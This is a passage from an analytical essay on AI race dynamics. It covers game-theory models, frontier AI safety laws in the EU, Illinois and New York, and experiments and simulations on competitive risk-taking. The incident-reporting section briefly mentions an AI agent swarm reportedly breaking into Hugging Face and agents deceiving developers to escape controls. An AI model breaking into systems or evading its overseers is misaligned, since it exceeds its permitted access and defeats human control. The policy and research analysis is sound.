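A rule also achieves much more if it binds every developer. If one developer alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which is just over a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. This counts against relying on one responsible company. Both sides can cite this result, because a binding speed limit regulates each developer and also ends the contest between them.

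However, the common rule in the table is extreme. It leaves 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research and lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. A common rule that delays the end of the race by at most a year can reduce the risk to 47 per cent at best.

In the model, safety rules reduce risk less if they don't also limit speed. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. If audits led every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall to 54 per cent. Developers would offset part of the extra safety by going faster, raising capability research to 75 per cent. With the same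 safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. Turning the accord into law would make it binding but still let each company choose its speed.

The model also shows that if every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone limiting their risk. This result fits neither side. Gan notes that in practice companies release research late and keep some of it private, and that foreign rivals would also read the published work.

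### What the laws require

The laws passed so far regulate safety practices rather than speed. The Illinois and New York laws followed California's and use nearly the same definitions. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many more models. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would regulate the most advanced models across the United States.

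| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarise its training data. For systemic risk, also test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
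| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents, hire an auditor every year | Independent auditors, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the main duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
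| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size | Publish model information, manage severe risks, report incidents, accept outside review | Independent verification organisations | $1 million per violation per day in an earlier draft |

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers give it more direct control over models than either American state has.

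Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model escaping control. Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments it has made of the risks from internal use.

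New York's law also takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, and it does not require an independent audit.

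Neither state sets a maximum level of risk for all developers. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises. Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* compares the Illinois law with securities regulation, because the law requires companies to disclose what they are doing and leaves others to judge it. Without a shared limit on risk, the common-floor argument is weaker for these laws. A company that promises strict tests has more ways to break the law than one that promises little, so a cautious developer may still be at a disadvantage. Some rules limit this problem. Companies may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and they must publish and justify any important change to a framework within 30 days.

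The fines are also small compared with the gains from speed. In Gan's model, a developer with an expected payoff of $100 billion would lose $2.75 billion by waiting alone for a month. That is roughly 900 times the largest fine for a single violation in either state. The EU's fines are a percentage of worldwide revenue, so they can reach $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

A federal law could replace this mixture of state rules. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft that would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive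 Discussion Draft* (2026) describes that draft, which gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already works with the leading companies voluntarily.

The dispute is mostly about what would happen to state laws. Trahan's office said the legislation would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By November, Trahan was reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could then ask for more than the federal minimum, which the first version would have prevented. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI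 systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will have to start again.

### Information, borders and thresholds

Illinois uses outside experts to audit developers, which helps address critics' objection that regulators know less about AI systems than the companies that build them. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, although a developer may forbid them to copy it or take notes.

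Audits do not fully solve the problem. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and although the Act bans payments that depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also checks whether the company has substantially met its legal duties, and a company could do that while building a dangerous model. But coordination would face the same difficulty, because rivals know even less about each other's unpublished work. Amodei's plan for pacing begins with outside evaluators for the same reason.

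Regulators can reach developers based elsewhere if they offer their models locally, which partly answers the objection that laws stop at borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer in the world. A company that moved its laboratory out of Illinois would still be covered if it kept customers there. The EU's rules likewise apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. This answer is weaker for a company or government that builds a powerful system abroad and keeps it for its own use, and it does not settle whether strict rules would let another country take the lead.

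States can also use their own laws to influence a federal one. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include audits at least roughly as demanding as those Illinois requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not attach this condition.

Thresholds based on computing power may become outdated. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed, regulators will have to watch many models that are no longer among the most capable, while better training methods could produce a dangerous model below it. The revenue test limits the main duties to large companies, but it exempts a well-funded newcomer that has trained a powerful model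 and sold very little.

Legislators have left some room to change the rules. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and impose the stricter duties on a model below it. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, although the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. Illinois requires its emergency agency to recommend updates every year, but the first report is not due until January 2029. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could emerge within six to twelve months, which would be before the first compulsory audit in Illinois.

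The threshold for reporting an incident may matter sooner. From January 2027, developers in both states must normally report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A swarm of agents could therefore break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, without the developer having to report it. The developer would have to report the break-in if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the agents had deceived the developer to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

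## Do people in a race respond to their own risk or to their rivals?

Supporters of regulating each developer assume that developers will be more careful if they face worse consequences for carelessness, while those who want to ease competitive pressure assume that developers respond more to their rivals. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment that bears on both assumptions, in which volunteers played companies. Players were more likely to take a risk after their rival had taken one, while raising the maximum risk to themselves from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. The results give some support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but they cannot show which kind of policy would work better.

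### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. The game is a version of a race model that Han had developed with other colleagues to study when penalties help. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each choice also earned points immediately:

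| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe move therefore earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

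Unsafe moves also put the player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, while losers kept their points however often they had chosen Unsafe. For players who won or tied, the chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, choosing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine meant a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

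Separate groups played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, under rules that were otherwise identical. Throughout the race, each player could see both players' last moves, points, accumulated risk and progress.

### What the rules reward

In a nine-round race where each player picks Safe or Unsafe at the start and never changes, two Safe players each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the tie, for a total of 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 21.6 points from the rounds and 100 for winning, but keeps the total of 121.6 only if there is no setback. Two Unsafe players each earn 68 points before accounting for the risk of a setback. The table shows a player's expected points in each case.

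| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 per cent risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who choose Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, Safe is the better reply to Safe and Unsafe is the better reply to Unsafe, so the race becomes an assurance game. At 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will do the same. At 90 per cent, it need only be 3 per cent sure, because racing is worth so little. Players who reasoned this way would therefore be far more careful at 90 per cent than at 60.

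People can also respond to what their rival did before, so Fernández Domingos and Han add two conditional strategies. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and after that both copy the rival's last move. The next table shows the average earnings of each of the four strategies, listed on the left, against each possible rival, calculated from the rules of the game at a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

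| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe | Against Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5 | 59 | 9 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 59 | 17 | 59 | 22 |
| **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** | 97 | 7 | 47 | 7 |

In each column, the strategy with the highest number is the best reply to that rival. Two Always Safe players are no longer in equilibrium, because one of them could play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, win by half a step at little risk, and earn 97. Two Always Unsafe players get only 7 each, and either could get 17 by switching to Conditionally Safe. If both players are Conditionally Safe, neither can do better than 59 by changing. Both playing Conditionally Safe is therefore the only equilibrium at 90 per cent.

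It is not an equilibrium at 60 per cent, where Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns about 62 against it. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibria consist of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which both choose Unsafe in every round when they meet.

Conditionally Safe does well against a reckless rival because it loses the race, and losers cannot suffer a setback. It falls half a step behind in the first round, then races just as recklessly and never catches up, so it is certain to keep its 17 points. If losers faced the same risk as winners, it would keep only about 3 points on average, less than the 7 from choosing Unsafe throughout, and two reckless players would again be in equilibrium. The most hopeful result in the theory therefore depends on a rule with no obvious counterpart in AI development, where a company in second place can still cause a disaster.

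### What the participants did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. On average, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and a person's general willingness to gamble to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. They measured this willingness by asking each player to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The results supported neither prediction.

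The result on gambling has little bearing on regulation, which changes the consequences of recklessness rather than people's taste for it. The result on private risk matters more. Players were no more careful when the private risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, even though the expected value of always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival falls from 49 points to 12. This would discourage a regulator who hoped to change behaviour by making a large private risk even larger.

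There is some evidence that people play Unsafe more often when the risk is smaller. Players chose Unsafe eight percentage points less often at a 60 per cent risk than at a 10 per cent risk, a statistically significant difference. (One of the paper's captions reverses the direction, but the summary figures show the most Unsafe play at 10 per cent.) This comparison is less reliable, however, because the researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results and ran each risk level on different dates. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble.

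The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest version of the main analysis, its coefficient is 0.607, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that would raise the chance to about 65 per cent. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

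The effect of the rival's move is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout, and in those pairs one player's Unsafe move will often follow the other's even if neither is responding. With the baselines included, the coefficient falls to 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). This estimate may be too low, since players who provoke each other also raise their pair's baseline, but the result still leaves real doubt about how strongly people copied their rivals.

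To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulate a population of imaginary players who tend to copy whoever earns more. A player using strategy B, with average earnings *f*<sub>B</sub>, adopts strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)]).

In the model, β measures how much earnings affect whom players copy. When β is 2, players almost always copy someone who earns five points more. Always Unsafe then dominates below a maximum risk of about 20 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe between 20 and 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe above 60 per cent, where Unsafe play almost disappears. But the real players chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

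The model fits the data best when β is only 0.01 and players often switch strategies at random. At that value, someone who earns 50 points more is copied only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who earns the same, so earnings have little effect on whom players copy. If the four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be Unsafe, so a model with this much randomness will be fairly close to the data even if its account of the race is wrong. The fit shows that copying rivals could produce the observed behaviour, but it adds little evidence that people in the race were copying their rivals.

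### Falling behind

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for each step ahead is −0.296, meaning that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This result is just significant (*p* = 0.048), and only with an adjustment for the player's first move (*p* = 0.113 without it). The adjustment may help because players who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead by choosing it, which hides any tendency to choose it less often when ahead. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly so.

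The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding the coefficients from the fullest analysis gives the following changes for a player one step further behind.

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 34% higher |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 16% lower |
| Both players Unsafe | 19% lower |

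Falling behind was associated with more recklessness mainly among players in pairs that had just been careful, and with less among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report tests of these combined effects. However, the effect of position did depend significantly on a player's own last move (*p* = 0.011), and this finding is better supported than the effect in the title.

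Even a clear effect of position would be hard to interpret, because losers could not suffer a setback. A player too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 points more from an Unsafe move than from a Safe one, at no risk. Suppose its rival is certain to win a nine-round race with about 110 points, and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. One more Unsafe move would earn the rival the same 1.4 points but raise its chance of a setback by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of about 11 points.

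A player who cared only about money and had no fear of losing would therefore be more reckless when hopelessly behind than when safely ahead. For the same reason, a rival's Unsafe move can make a player's own Unsafe moves less risky, because it lowers the player's chance of winning. The experiment was meant to separate how people respond to their own risk from how they respond to their rivals, but under these rules a player's own risk depends partly on what the rival does.

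### From the results to policy

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of their experiment's limits. The findings about rivals came from exploratory analyses run after the preregistered predictions failed. A player's last move also depends on what happened earlier in the race, so its association with the rival's next move may not be causal. These limits are reasons to repeat the experiment, but the recommendation to reduce competitive pressure has a more basic problem.

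Every participant faced one rival, with the same prize and the same rules for winning it. The researchers could have measured how much recklessness came from the competition by varying any of these conditions, for example by having some participants play alone, against more rivals, or for a smaller prize. Some of the recklessness may have had nothing to do with the race, since Unsafe moves paid more in every round.

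The experiment did not include any coordination measure either. Players could not talk to each other, make promises or agree to slow down. The paper suggests improving transparency, among other measures. But the players could already see each other's moves and accumulated risk, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They might have chosen it even more often without that information, but the result gives no reason to expect transparency alone to be enough.

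The private risk in the game was also quite different from a fine. A fine can follow every violation, whereas a setback happened by chance, only at the end of the race, and only to players who won or tied. People may respond differently to a certain loss than to one they might escape. Because all the risk was private, the experiment also left out harm to outsiders, which is much of the argument for regulation.

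The remaining argument for coordination is modest. If people do respond to one Unsafe move with another, preventing the first could keep both players careful for longer. A penalty that both expected to be enforced might do that just as well as an agreement.

### Contests that vary the competition

Other researchers have varied the strength of competition directly, in simpler contests unrelated to AI. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) put 192 Norwegian students into groups that competed for a cash prize. Each student started every round with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery that paid out one time in five. Whoever had the most points after the lottery won the prize.

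The best bet was always zero, however many contestants there were, so the size of the group gave students no good reason to bet more. In a group of four, a student who bet less than everyone else had a 51 per cent chance of the prize, because they won unless one of the other three won the lottery. A student who relied on the lottery had only a 20 per cent chance of winning it.

Competition increased risk-taking in this experiment even though the risks brought no advantage. The average bet was about 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four. It rose to 50 when groups of four also learned the winner's total after each round. The race experiment lacked this comparison, and the result supports the view that competition can cause recklessness.

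In Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment, students bet more after seeing a winner with a high total. But when they saw that the winner had exactly 100 points, and so had probably bet nothing, they were more likely to bet nothing themselves. If companies behave similarly, the effect of proposals for them to share more information could depend on what they share. Publishing a rival's successes could make the race more reckless, while showing that a careful rival had done well could make it less reckless. However, the experiment disclosed only the winner's result, and an evaluator inside a company could report much more.

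The number of competitors may affect risk-taking less when performance has little influence on who wins. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests with two and eight players. In some, performing better only improved a player's chance of the prize, while in others the best performer always won it. Their results suggest that people are especially inclined to take risks when there are many players and winning depends heavily on performance. This dependence on performance is close to what Dafoe means by competitive pressure.

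Contest experiments have produced mixed results. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024), Embrey, Seel and Reiss had participants decide when to stop a risky task. They concluded that some people are inclined to take risks for the sake of it, and that contest rewards might even displace this inclination. Measuring the effect of competition therefore requires a comparison group that does not compete.

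The choice between policies is difficult because cutting corners may improve a developer's chance of winning an AI race, and these experiments also leave that out. The students in Stavanger who bet were instead making a mistake that cost them money, which a company with expert advisers might avoid. None of these contests compared weaker competition with a penalty for taking risks.

### Simulated AI races

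The tabletop game Intelligence Rising is closer to a real AI race but gives weaker evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams played governments and technology companies, usually the United States, China and a leading company from each. Each turn, they divided their research effort and took political actions, some in secret.

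In the games, races between companies almost always developed when their research was public. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players worked on AI or were training to do so. Some government teams that had fallen behind attacked the leading team.

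Coordination was usually necessary for a good outcome, but it was hard to achieve. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party cheated. When cooperation succeeded, it was generally because a government had taken over a company or formed a partnership with it.

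This supports the view that competition is the problem, but not the idea that rivals can solve it by themselves. It also provides little evidence about how well regulation would work. Governments in the game were mostly slow and reactive, and teams rarely made audits a priority. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out later games that added more detailed policies for governing advanced AI.

The games were not controlled experiments, and their designers had built some of these patterns into the rules. For example, companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when cheating put little future cooperation at risk. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, interpreted players' actions as they ran it, and wrote the paper. They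 filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for estimating how often real agreements would fail.

### An experiment that would compare the two policies

A direct test could use the same race game, with a maximum private risk of 60 per cent, and vary the competition and the penalties separately. Both need to vary because the fine needed to deter an Unsafe move depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race by half a step and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 103 points, so a fine would have to exceed 44 points to deter it. If the winner got 60 points and the loser 40, instead of 100 and nothing, the same move would raise expected earnings only to about 66, and a fine of 7 would be enough.

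Researchers could assign pairs at random to these groups:

| Group | Prize for winner and loser | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original race | 100 and 0 | None |
| Weaker competition | 60 and 40 | None |
| Fine | 100 and 0 | Each Unsafe move costs its player 7 points |
| Weaker competition and fine | 60 and 40 | Each Unsafe move costs its player 7 points |
| Joint commitment | 100 and 0 | Before the race, both players may accept a binding promise to choose Safe, which takes effect only if both do |
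| No rival | A fixed 50 points | None |

The first four groups would show how much each policy achieves alone and whether each works better with the other. The fifth would test an actual coordination measure, and comparing it with a promise that players could break would show how much its effect depends on enforcement. The last would show how often people choose Unsafe when there is no race to win.

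All the groups should play during the same period, and losers should face the same chance of a setback as winners. The game would also need some shared risk. For example, each Unsafe move could increase the chance that a charity loses a donation, so players could harm someone outside the race. Half the pairs in each group could play with this rule and half without it.

Researchers should measure total expected harm as well as the number of Unsafe moves, particularly if players can choose how fast to go. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, audits that make safety research more productive reduce the risk, but developers respond by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. A policy could therefore look successful because each step is safer, even though players take more steps.

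The experiment would have to be larger than the one by Fernández Domingos and Han. Each group would need about 140 players to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the eight-point difference between their 10 and 60 per cent groups, and more if the two players in a pair behave alike. Finding out whether the two policies reinforce each other would take several times as many. Volunteers playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives with a company to protect. A smaller version with people who work on AI would help to check this and looks feasible, since AI companies arranged four of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

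## When penalties and voluntary commitments make developers safer

The race game in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment came from a series of models that Han began publishing with other colleagues in 2019. The models show when penalising unsafe development does more good than harm, which the experiment left open. In the models, penalties help when the risk is moderate. They are unnecessary when the risk is so high that developers are careful anyway. When the risk is low, they can cause over-regulation, which means penalising fast development whose benefits exceed its risks. However, the models leave out harm to the public, so the case against penalties at low risk is weaker than it looks.

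### Copying what pays

The models use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to study contests between animals (Han, 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). Players tend to copy whoever earns more and sometimes switch strategy at random, as in the simulation that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their results. Strategies that earn more therefore spread, and researchers calculate how much of the time the population uses each one.

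The first model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), has rules similar to the experiment's, except that the race ends when a developer completes *W* steps. An Unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a Safe one. The winner receives a prize *B*, but a winner that was always Unsafe loses everything with probability *r*, the private risk. Each round, developers also share a small income from the market, and Safe developers pay a small cost.

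### Where the dilemma begins and ends

Suppose the prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. Two Safe developers finish after *W* rounds and split the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two Unsafe developers finish in *W*/*s* rounds, so each earns *s* times as much per round if it avoids a setback. An Unsafe developer racing a Safe one takes the whole prize, and the Safe one gets nothing. If we count what each of two Safe developers earns as 1, the payoffs to the developer on the left are:

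| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *r*) | *s*(1 − *r*) |

Two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones if 1 is more than *s*(1 − *r*), or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Developers may still not end up Safe. In a large population, copying favours the strategy that earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe. Safe earns more if 1 + 0 is greater than 2*s*(1 − *r*) + *s*(1 − *r*), or

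*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Both results match the paper. If Unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as Safe ones, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Including the market income and safety costs from the paper's main examples changes the thresholds only slightly, to about 34 and 78 per cent, if nobody detects Unsafe developers. The next table shows the payoffs at four levels of risk.

| Private risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Better for both | What copying leads to |
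|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safe | Safe |

When the risk is below 33 per cent, speed is worth it and developers choose it without encouragement. Above 78 per cent, the risk is enough to make them careful. Between these thresholds is the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more if they were all Safe, but copying one another leads them to be Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that only this zone needs regulation.

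The dilemma zone contains both of the games described at the start. The race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and an assurance game from 67 to 78 per cent. Better information could be enough in the assurance game, but at a risk of 70 per cent it would have to make a developer at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be Safe.

Adding Conditionally Safe developers, which retaliate by copying their rival's last move, doesn't change either threshold because they still lose to Unsafe developers.

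More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With *N* developers, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*),

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With five developers the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a single Unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones. This agrees with the models described earlier in which adding competitors increases the danger.

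When the prize is very distant, the problem can reverse. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and nobody detects Unsafe developers. Two Unsafe developers then earn more than two Safe ones if the risk is below 50 per cent, but conditional developers can take over once the risk passes 25 per cent. Between those values, Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking. This advice depends on the rule that losers never suffer a setback, which protects a conditional developer racing an Unsafe rival. If the winner's setback also wipes out the rival's earnings, as in the paper's supplement, the range between 25 and 50 per cent disappears.

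### What sanctions and rewards cost

The 2019 model already includes a mild penalty. With some probability, an Unsafe developer is found out and loses its market income for that round. If the prize is large and close, this penalty changes neither threshold, even when the developer also loses its income in later rounds. A penalty has to be large compared with the prize to change what developers do.

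As a rough estimate from the payoffs above, if the risk is 50 per cent, a fine would have to exceed a quarter of the prize to make Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. For a prize of $100 billion, that is $25 billion, more than 8,000 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois or New York.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), therefore looks at penalties that competitors impose on a developer's speed. A Safe developer can slow down a rival that was Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but doing so also slows the Safe developer.

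Suppose punishing costs both developers the same speed, *a*. In a long race, copying favours punishers over Unsafe developers when the risk is above roughly

1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*a*).

With no penalty, the threshold is 78 per cent, as before. It falls to 71 per cent if the punisher and the developer it punishes each lose half a step per round, and to 60 per cent if each loses a full step, which stops the punisher. If each loses one and a half steps, neither moves forward and the threshold falls to 33 per cent, so punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

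Punishment can therefore work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. Punishers lose little when they meet each other, because they have nothing to punish, while an Unsafe developer earns much less whenever it meets a punisher. But other Safe developers can leave the punishing to the punishers. If too many do, Unsafe developers spread again, and the population can cycle between punishers, Safe developers that don't punish, and Unsafe developers.

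Over-regulation occurs when punishment slows the punisher only a little but the offender a lot. Suppose the punisher loses 0.3 steps per round and the offender loses a full step. The punisher then moves at 0.7 steps per round and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Copying then favours punishers over Unsafe developers at any level of risk, even zero, where two Unsafe developers would earn 50 per cent more than two Safe ones.

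Rewards work differently. A Safe developer can slow itself down to speed up another Safe one, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. If the reward adds *g* to the other developer's speed and costs the giver *a*, givers have the advantage over Unsafe developers when the risk is above

1 − (1 + *g* − *a*)/(3*s*).

A reward that moves the recipient three extra steps per round and sets the giver back one and a half lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 per cent. A reward that sets the giver back as much as it helps the recipient doesn't change the threshold, whereas a punishment that slows the punisher as much as its target can still help. Givers remain rare because a Safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better. But givers can help Safe developers replace Unsafe ones before dying out themselves.

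In most of the dilemma zone, punishment reduces Unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient much more. Unlike punishment, rewards don't cause over-regulation when risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

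The best results for rewards may have no practical equivalent, because it is hard to imagine a legal way for one AI company to add three steps to a competitor's speed while giving up half as much speed itself. Giving companies the power to slow their rivals also invites abuse. The model avoids this problem by assuming that only Safe developers punish and that they punish only Unsafe ones.

### Penalties only for broken promises

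A regulator that doesn't know the risk cannot tell whether it is in the dilemma zone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to be subject to penalties. Before a race, each developer can offer to be Safe. The commitment takes effect only if both offer, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. There are five strategies:

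| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Committer | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise Unsafe |
| Punishing committer | Yes | The same, but also punishes a rival that breaks its commitment |
| Cheat | Yes | Always Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | Always Unsafe, without penalty |
| Independent Safe developer | No | Always Safe |

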